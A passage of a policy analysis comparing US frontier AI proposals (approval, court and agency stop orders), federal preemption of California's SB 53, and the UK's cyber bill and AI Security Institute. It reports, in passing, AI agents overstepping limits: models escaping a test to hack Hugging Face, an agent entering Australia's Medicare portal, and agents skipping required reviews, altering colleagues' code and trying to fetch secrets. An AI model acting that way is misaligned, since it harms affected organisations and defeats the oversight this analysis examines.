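- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors
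- safety thresholds that companies must meet before making their models more capable

Amodei would now let states set stricter rules. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new law, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These are real concessions, especially on state law. Anthropic says it has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also plans to try a waiting period of its own, but of only 14 days. It could reasonably argue that a longer wait would put it at a disadvantage unless its competitors had to wait too, which is a good argument for a law.

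The outline did not satisfy people who want a ban. Safety experts told Common Dreams that it would not stop the most dangerous advances (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's*, 2026), and Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

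OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). It had already published a blueprint for a federal framework that included tests for severe risks, transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Congress would have to fund and develop those methods first for the requirements to have much effect. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials stop a model without going to court first.

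Industry support for regulation puzzles Trump, who asked when business leaders had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". One answer is that they don't expect these rules to ruin them. Large AI companies can afford audits, and a single federal law could spare them stricter state ones. Their proposals may still be good, but Congress has reason to look closely at the thresholds and at any limits on the government's powers. Anthropic's outline is more credible than its draft in this respect, because the outline would leave state law and ordinary lawsuits in place.

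### Approval, court order or agency order?

| | Approval before release | Court order | Agency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
| If the government does nothing | The model stays unreleased | The model can go ahead | The model can go ahead |
| Who must make the case | Developer | Commerce Department, to a judge | Commerce Secretary, in a written finding |
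| Speed in an emergency | No order needed before release | Depends on the court | Takes effect when served |
| Main danger of abuse | Officials delay a release or demand favors | Officials refuse to bring a case | Officials punish a company before a court can review the order |

Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, if a company finished a model on 1 March and wanted to release it that day, the NSA could keep it off the market until 30 April. This would give the NSA a chance to find out whether the model is dangerous before anyone else can use it. If the model is safe, the public would lose two months of its benefits and the company two months of sales.

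Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the company could release the model on 1 March. If officials discovered a grave danger on 5 March, the Commerce Secretary could serve an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act the same day. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to prepare a case and persuade a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but the evidence would be highly technical and some of it might be classified, which could slow a ruling. Under either proposal, users might already have had access for several days. If the company had published the weights, no order could retrieve every copy.

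The burden of proof may matter even more than speed. Catastrophic risks are so hard to measure that whoever has to prove their case will often lose. A court order would be hardest to get when a model had worrying abilities but no one could say how likely a disaster was. Under an approval system, a regulator without good tests must either keep safe models waiting or approve dangerous ones based on their paperwork. The gap in methods that the Institute for Security and Technology found in OpenAI's blueprint would therefore hurt a licensing system badly.

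A judge offers companies the best protection against political retaliation. An administration that quarreled with a developer could use a licensing system to delay its models without formally refusing them. A deadline like the one in the Gottheimer–Lawler bill limits that danger, but it also lets an understaffed agency approve a model by accident. An agency order protects companies less than a judge but more than a licensing system, because officials must put their reasons in writing but can act before a court reviews them.

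Officials can also abuse these powers by not using them. Under both Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act, an emergency stop depends on the Commerce Department. A Secretary who thought fears about AI were a hoax might ignore an evaluator's warning. An approval system reduces this risk because a model needs a decision in its favor, though a sympathetic regulator could approve everything. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the checking at first and keep its authority after private auditors take over. That protects against failures by the auditors but not by the officials. Congress could let a licensed evaluator take its findings to court if the Secretary fails to act.

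A check that applied only to public releases would have come too late to stop OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face in July, because nobody had yet applied to release them. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act can cover development and internal use, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that they require a catastrophic risk, which the attack may not have posed. The SAFE AI Act covers the period before release better because government evaluators would test models before internal deployment.

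The best arrangement would probably combine these powers. Congress could require tests before both internal use and public release, with a firm deadline for the government to respond. For emergencies, it could keep the FRONTIER Act's agency orders but let a court review the first order within days, which the July bill doesn't allow. This would let officials act on incomplete evidence but prevent them from keeping a company's model offline for weeks without court review.

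Any power to order a stop also depends on the company being able to carry out the order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* recommends asking whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure before an emergency. Requiring companies to maintain an off-switch and practice using it would therefore be useful under any of these systems, even if Congress gave the Homeland Security Department no power to use it.

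## Would a federal law override California's?

Congress could override SB 53 with a statute that says so, but had not passed one by early December 2026. The White House and federal agencies have tried to hold back state AI laws without Congress, but so far no court has ruled in their favor. How much of SB 53 would remain in force under the FRONTIER Act depends on a few words in the bill that have changed twice since June.

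### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. When a federal law displaces a state one, lawyers call it preemption, and it can happen in three ways.

Congress expressly preempts state law when it includes a clause in a statute barring states from regulating something. Any lawsuit is then mostly about what the clause covers.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. A stricter state rule doesn't necessarily conflict with a federal one. For example, a developer that must report an incident to the federal government within 72 hours and to a state within 24 can do both.

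Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room to regulate it. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, though it let California block new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute, so it would be hard to argue that field preemption applies to frontier AI.

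An executive order can't override a state law by itself. The Constitution ranks itself, treaties and federal laws above state law, and an executive order is none of these. A federal agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. So the president can tell federal lawyers to sue California, but he can't order California's attorney general to stop enforcing SB 53.

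### The attempts so far

The first attempt to override state AI laws was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws regulating AI. It offered no federal rules to replace them. Supporters tried a five-year version as a compromise, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

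That November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", but Congress passed the bill without preemption.

On 11 December 2025, with the defense bill still before Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to fight state AI laws in court. The order also withholds some federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous", Broadband Breakfast reported. This is the money left over after states have paid for building networks. A state can keep its law and give up the money, but it could also argue in court that Congress, which controls federal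 spending, never attached that condition.

The task force still needs a legal argument that can win. Preemption is a weak argument without a federal AI statute, so government lawyers would probably also argue that state laws burden interstate commerce. The White House's March 2026 framework for Congress supports this argument by calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But the argument is harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that set welfare standards for pork from pigs raised in other states.

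On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would treat state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC has the better argument if the FTC relies on the statement alone, because a policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and courts no longer have to defer to such readings. Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory for Colorado's rules on automated decisions, the theory would not clearly apply to a California law about publishing safety plans.

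Colorado could have been the first real test, because the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over its law. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have encouraged the change, although Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025. EPIC complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

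Political pressure has worked faster. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, and considered the bill "unfixable". HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters don't seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

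This year's defense bill could in theory carry a preemption clause too. The AI measures under negotiation concern chip exports, and neither Lau and colleagues' roundup of 1 December nor Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* mentions a preemption clause among them. The final text was still open at that point, so a clause could still be added, but Democrats have little reason to agree to one a month before they take over both chambers. Jung (2026) also concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise.

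### Three versions of the clause

Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner on preemption for months before Trahan agreed, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Their bill has since had three different clauses on state law:

| | June draft | July bill, section 9(b) | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Enforce any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model | Impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Rely on rules weaker than the federal ones |
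| What states would keep | General laws; rules on AI after its deployment | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protections for minors; rules on the state's own AI purchases | Rules "more protective" than the federal ones |
| Duration | Three years | No expiry date in the sponsor's summary | Not known without the bill text |

The June clause was the broadest. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan tried to soften it by saying that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt others, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. But the draft itself makes no such distinction, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out. A "federalized" state law would also have stopped applying, with a federal version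 in its place.

The July bill limited preemption to the subjects it regulates. That limit won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The November outline would leave states much more power than the first two versions. It would set a federal minimum that states could exceed, while the earlier versions would have barred states from going beyond federal law, at least on the subjects they covered.

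### What would be left of SB 53 and Illinois's audit?

The table shows how each clause would affect California's main duties and the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028. The entries for section 9(b) are based on the assumption that the clause covers existing laws. The entries for the floor compare state duties with those in the July bill, because Trahan's new text isn't out.

| State duty | June draft | Section 9(b) | November floor |
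|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Overridden | Overridden | Mostly overridden |
| Follow the framework | Overridden | Doubtful | Mostly overridden |
| Publish a transparency report | Doubtful | Overridden | Depends on whether equal rules survive |
| Send summaries on internal use | Probably overridden | Probably overridden | Depends on whether equal rules survive |
| Report incidents | Doubtful for models already released | Overridden | Mostly overridden |
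| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Doubtful | Survives |
| Protect whistleblowers | Doubtful | Probably survives | Survives |
| Undergo Illinois's annual audit | Overridden | Overridden | Depends on whether equal rules survive |

The doubts about the June draft are over which duties count as development and which as deployment. California requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, so the state could argue that the duty concerns deployment and falls outside the freeze. A developer would answer that the report describes tests done before release. The state could also argue that its whistleblower rules would survive, since they regulate how a company treats its staff, not how it builds a model.

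Section 9(b) would avoid that dispute but create others. Its three areas don't plainly include the duty to follow a framework, which is about conduct more than transparency, but developers would point out that the July bill puts its own version of that duty in a section called "Transparency and reporting". Whistleblower protection is an easier case because it fits none of the three areas. This matters because the July bill has none of its own.

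The clause also covers only obligations on developers, so California's new register of AI auditors, which puts obligations on the auditors, would probably survive. The emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom's panel wants might also survive section 9(b), because it isn't a transparency, audit or reporting rule. Under the July bill, federal officials can stop a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the Commerce Secretary's orders, but that limit doesn't apply to states. A company could still argue conflict preemption if, for example, the Secretary had examined a model and let it run, and California then shut it down.

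Section 9(b) could free some companies from a state duty without imposing a federal one. Suppose a frontier developer earned $600 million last year and has spent $700 million on AI over the past 36 months. SB 53 requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, but the federal bill would not, because the company has spent less than $1 billion. If section 9(b) overrode SB 53, the company would no longer need a safety framework. If the federal bill instead set only a floor, California could argue that its duty is more protective than having none and keep enforcing it.

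There could also be a gap in time, because the July bill gives large developers a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives no separate starting date for section 9. If that section took effect at once, California's framework duty could end a year before the federal one started. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

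### What do "new" and "more protective" mean?

California would say that SB 53 isn't a "new" obligation, because it has been in force since January 2026. On that reading, section 9(b) would leave the law in place but stop the state from strengthening it. California could keep its 15-day deadline for incident reports but not shorten it to the 48 hours that Newsom's panel recommends. Illinois would have a slightly weaker case, because it passed its audit rule in 2026 but won't require audits until 2028.

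Developers would argue that "new" means additional to the duties in the federal act, whatever the date of the state law. The summary from Trahan's office supports that reading, since it lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. But judges start with the statute's wording, and some give little weight to what its sponsors say about it. California also couldn't rely on a presumption that its law survives, because the Supreme Court said in 2016 that there is no such presumption where Congress has written an express preemption clause. The sponsors could remove the uncertainty by naming the three laws in the bill or giving a cutoff date.

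It is unclear which state laws the floor would spare. Broadband Breakfast reports that "more protective" state laws would survive, while Kasanmascheff writes that the outline would generally spare those "at least as protective". The wording would decide whether state duties that match the federal ones survive. Illinois's annual audit resembles the one in the July bill, so it might be overridden under the first wording and survive under the second.

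The answer also depends on whether the laws are compared as a whole or one duty at a time. SB 53 gives developers 12 days longer to report incidents than the federal bill would, but it protects whistleblowers and bans a wider range of misleading statements. Comparing the whole laws means deciding whether whistleblower protection outweighs the slower reporting. Comparing single duties is easier and would give companies a mixture of federal and state rules. For example, California might lose its 15-day deadline but keep its 24-hour deadline for threats to life if the federal act had nothing as fast.

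Older federal laws offer two models for deciding whether a state's rules stand. The federal health privacy law allows "more stringent" state rules, and courts settle disputes, usually one provision at a time. The Clean Air Act lets California set its own car emission standards if they are at least as protective "in the aggregate", but the state needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency. With a waiver, companies get a clear answer before they have to comply, but the federal government can block the state's rules. In 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of California's waivers. For frontier AI, leaving disputes to the courts seems safer for the states, even though companies might wait years for a final answer.

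### One rulebook or many?

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group which favors preemption, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reports. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it's little help in judging a law as narrow as SB 53.

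CCIA's practical complaints are more convincing. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. According to Keith, its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information needed to do so. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance becomes too hard. But these examples concern how companies offer services to the public, and section 9(b) would leave most such laws in place. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

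The argument for a single set of national rules on frontier models is mainly about who should decide them. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". A disaster caused by a model trained in San Francisco could hurt people in every state, most of whom can't vote in California. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the state frontier laws into federal law and then preempt the states. This would keep the duties states have already imposed but end their power to add more.

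State lawmakers object most to losing that power. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures". The dispute over development and deployment shows how companies could attempt this. Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The Hugging Face breach supports his point. In July 2026 it exposed a gap in California's definition of an incident, and by November the governor's panel had recommended a fix. Under the June draft, California would have had to wait for Congress to act or for the freeze to end before adopting it.

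Trahan's office answered the complaint about the freeze by arguing that an expiry date would force Congress to revisit the subject. It also stressed that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, so the public would not depend on Washington alone. Those are reasonable protections against a lazy or hostile Justice Department, but they don't help a state that discovers a danger the federal rules never covered.

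The two sides are closer on frontier rules than their slogans suggest. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, roughly as section 9(b) does. That division would also override much of his own Utah bill, which he plans to bring back. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the industry wants a harmonized national approach. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct clashes. If Congress did that, companies would have one standard in practice until some state went further.

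A federal floor, which states could exceed, would therefore suit frontier AI better than a ceiling. The companies covered are few and rich, and they can usually satisfy several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. Audits are the exception, because Illinois, California and Washington could each demand a different examination of the same model. Congress could reduce that burden by requiring states to accept a federal audit for the questions it covers, while letting them ask for more.

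None of the three panelists expected Congress to settle this soon. Butler didn't think a bill would become law within a year, Fiefia wasn't confident that a comprehensive one would, and Schruers expected only some federal movement. California's legislature could strengthen SB 53 in the meantime, and any later federal clause would then have more state law to override.

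## What has the UK promised, and what is it legislating?

Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the government had published no bill to do so. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had nearly finished, mainly regulates companies that run essential services. An October addition would let the government investigate some incidents involving AI agents, but AI developers would still have no general duty to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents.

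### From white paper to no bill

In March 2023 the Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a statement of policy that often comes before a bill). It proposed that existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, with no new AI regulator or law. For example, the medicines regulator would check a tool that reads X-rays, and the financial regulator would check one that approves loans. The regulators were to follow five principles that had no legal force: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions.

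This plan regulates the uses of AI better than it regulates frontier models. The financial regulator can stop a bank from relying on a bad model, but no regulator is responsible for how the developer trains and tests it. The Conservatives partly accepted this in February 2024, when they said developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding rules.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In its first King's Speech, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but the accompanying list of bills included no AI bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would come within the next year. It would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the government's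 AI institute independent of ministers.

In early 2025 ministers delayed their AI bill, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration. By the summer they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed it further. Combining the two subjects was probably a mistake, because the creative industries and AI companies were already fighting over whether models could train on copyrighted work, while safety rules for a handful of developers had far fewer opponents. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill.

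### Who is in charge

Andy Burnham is prime minister in December 2026. At the start of the year the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held most AI policy, but several departments now share it. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has a seat in cabinet. The Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published his main speech on AI, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Cyber security has its own minister, Liz Lloyd, at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while the security minister, Dan Jarvis, leads a cross-government program against cyberattacks.

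On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). That gives AI more senior attention than it had under one department. But a frontier AI bill would need a single department to write it and take it through Parliament, and the government has not named one.

### An institute without powers

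The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest part of the British system. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has more than a hundred technical experts, who test the most powerful models, often before release, and study how they behave.

No law gives AISI the right to demand a model, inspect a developer's offices or delay a release, so it tests models only when developers let it. In 2026 it also needed permission from the US government. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing new American models, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing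 AI risks* (2026) says this followed work with leading developers and the US government.

A British law might not have prevented the interruption, since Google could hardly have followed a UK order if the US government had forbidden it to. But the law could have given the UK bargaining power. If companies could not sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, American officials would have had to weigh lost sales against any benefit from the block.

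Because AISI depends on the developers' goodwill, it also has a reason to be careful about criticizing them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. AISI has still warned about the general danger. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. It added that companies were already using AI to help build their next models, but that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do this without people.

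The government has given AISI money instead of legal powers. On 24 October, ahead of the budget, it announced an extra £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The extra money will help AISI examine models more thoroughly, but only those it can get access to.

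In his October speech, Narayan compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament's laws to protect children in mills achieved little until 1833, when the government created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. He concluded that new laws aren't enough without expert institutions. That is true, but the 1833 inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills. AISI has no equivalent right, though it has far more than four experts.

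### Whom the cyber bill covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates regulations from 2018. These cover operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with some digital service providers, as a minister explained in a speech that Westminster Brief reproduces. They must protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. The bill would add:

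- data centers
- medium and large managed service providers, which run other organizations' IT or cyber security
- companies that control at least 300 megawatts of electricity use through smart appliances such as car chargers
- suppliers that a regulator designates as critical, such as a company selling chemicals to a water supplier

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the UK's cyber security rules to about 1,000 service providers for the first time, according to ADS's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* says twelve regulators would enforce the rules, each in its own sector. Several regulators could designate the same supplier, so they would have to coordinate, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

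Companies would have to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours. As introduced in November 2025, the bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could owe up to £400 million for a serious breach, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. If the bill did cover a frontier developer, that developer would have much more reason to comply with it than with SB 53.

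The bill has taken a year so far. It had not passed when the last parliamentary session ended in April 2026, and the government carried it over, as Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reported. MPs debated its remaining Commons stages on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It then moved to the Lords, where it went through committee in September.

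### What Narayan floated in October

On 12 October Narayan said the government would consider strengthening the bill and the wider cyber rules against AI risks. The Cabinet Office's announcement mentions loss of control over autonomous systems and better ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The plans were still provisional, and ministers would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

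In February, eight months before Narayan's speech, the Conservative frontbencher Ben Spencer had proposed a similar reporting requirement. Under his amendment, incident reports would state whether an autonomous or adaptive AI system had failed in a way the sector had not seen before. The amendment, which TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) reproduces, included failures whose effects someone had "mitigated or prevented", so it would have covered some near misses.

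Narayan had good reason to worry about delayed reports. In a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose it. Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a similar major attack, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a cyber security company, told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would have little effect unless companies also monitored what their agents were doing. A company can't report an incident within 24 hours if it doesn't notice it for months. Baker also said the result would depend on how the rules defined "frontier" and "incident" and which organizations they covered.

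In the speech, Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. Current British law doesn't require them to comply.

### The AI clause

The government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October. It would help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A consultation with industry and secondary legislation would follow. (Secondary legislation means regulations that ministers make under an act. Parliament can usually accept or reject them but not change them.)

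Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and punish those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power that lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

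Both accounts could be right, because Miller describes the event that triggers the power, while Smith focuses on what officials could then do. If so, a developer might have to answer questions or run tests after something had gone wrong, but it would have no duty to prevent the accident or report it first. It's not surprising that Smith, who opposes the clause, stresses how far the power reaches, or that Miller stresses what it misses, since he is promoting more monitoring of AI agents, as his company, HelmGuard, does with its own.

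MPs debated the bill again in late November, after the Lords had added AI agents to it, although Smith had complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, on 26 October. The debate still supports her worry about scrutiny. According to Miller, when Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked what sort of incident the clause was meant for, the minister had no example ready and suggested he might reply by letter. If the minister can't readily say what a power is for, developers will find it hard to know when they must comply.

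A bill that starts in the Commons normally returns there from the Lords for MPs to consider the Lords' changes. The cyber bill had therefore nearly finished its passage by December. On 30 November Burnham confirmed that the government meant to pass it. Ministers planned one more amendment, which would require a review of whether the rules should cover government services.

### Would developers have a duty?

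The bill gives a company no standing duty merely because it develops a frontier model. A developer that runs a data center in Britain or sells cloud computing there might still have to secure those services, but that duty wouldn't require it to test its models for dangerous abilities.

A regulator could also designate a developer as a critical supplier, which Smith says might happen if an energy company or data center used the developer's model. Designation makes sense if a power network depends on an AI agent to keep running. It's less convincing for an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, because the developer may not know that the network is using the model and has no contract with its operator.

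Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tried to settle the question more directly with an amendment, published by UK Parliament, that would add "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service. They wanted to find out whether the bill already covered generative AI models, including agents. Members of the Lords often use such probing amendments to get an answer from ministers without expecting to change the law.

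The table shows how the bill would apply to four events if no regulator has designated the AI developer as a critical supplier. It relies on Miller's account of the AI clause.

| Event | Who must report it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A power company's AI agent cuts off part of a city | The power company, within 24 hours | Possibly answer questions from the government |
| Staff stop the same agent just in time | Probably nobody | Nothing |
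| Criminals use AI to attack the benefits system | Nobody, unless the bill is extended to government services | Nothing |
| Models escape from a test and hack a company in the US | Nobody, unless a regulated British service suffers too | Nothing |

The second row matters most for preventing accidents. Miller says agents at his company changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and in one case tried to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defenses stopped that attempt, so no incident occurred. He thinks reporting a case like this would be voluntary under the bill, and that it might not be reported at all.

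The case in the third row resembles the attack that disrupted some of the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) online services in late November. Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, although the government has not published a forensic finding. He mentioned the cyber bill in his response, but the bill as it stood would not have required the DWP to report the attack. The planned amendment would only order a review of that gap.

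The fourth row is the Hugging Face breach, which Miller says is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. But the new clause probably wouldn't have applied to the breach, because OpenAI was testing its own models in the United States and no British essential service is known to have failed.

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in early September ministers were exploring stronger powers that would restrict access to AI systems posing serious risks to national security. Neither Smith nor Miller describes such a power in the October clause.

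### What Parliament's critics want instead

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, offered the most direct answer to AISI's weakness. He proposed adding a clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for the institute to a bill already going through Parliament, according to parliamentary committee papers. This would have given AISI a role in law. But developers might be less open with AISI if it could punish them, and it would need lawyers and investigators as well as researchers. A separate enforcement body could avoid these problems, as long as AISI had a right to see the models.

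An amendment from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would give ministers an emergency power to act when they reasonably believe that an AI system used or deployed by a data center has helped to compromise important computer systems. MPs had not decided on the amendment in early June. It could deal with a rogue agent running in a British data center, but not with one running abroad. After Narayan's speech, Richard Wainwright of Okta, an identity security company, also called for the bill to consider kill switches.

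Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, has proposed a separate Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which would create an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to appoint a responsible officer and allow accredited outsiders to audit their systems. Anyone training a model would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they used.

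The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. Private members' bills can't be carried over between sessions, so that version lapsed in April 2026, and any new one has to start again. The bill has no computing threshold, so a shop that uses a chatbot would face some of the same duties as OpenAI unless ministers exempted the shop. The audit requirement would be valuable for frontier developers, but the rest of the bill isn't designed around catastrophic risk.

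In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI act and a single regulator. A single regulator could cover subjects that existing regulators miss, and people harmed by AI would know where to complain. It could also pool scarce expertise, since twelve cyber regulators can't each hire a team that understands frontier models. But a comprehensive act would have to settle arguments about policing, employment, privacy and probably copyright, and could take years. A short bill on frontier models could come first without preventing the larger one.

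ControlAI, a campaign group, has asked parliamentarians to support that. By December 2025 more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and its warning that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. On 19 November 2026 Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a Commons debate in which he argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology. This support can't get a bill passed without the government's help, but it makes it easier for a minister who wants a frontier bill to ask for one.

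### Are the reasons for waiting good ones?

Ministers say they have not legislated on frontier AI because existing law already covers many uses of AI, one country can't manage global risks alone, and they want to avoid discouraging investment. The same caution shaped the cyber bill. Narayan told the Commons committee that the government must "avoid creating unnecessary burdens where other measures are available", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*.

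Since 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society, has criticized the UK's reliance on existing regulators. It argued then that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator that could deal with AI properly, and that many regulators lacked the powers and money they needed. It has also argued that voluntary access to models is too weak a basis for testing them. The 2026 block on AISI's access supports this last point, although a government imposed the block and the institute had mainly been concerned about companies.

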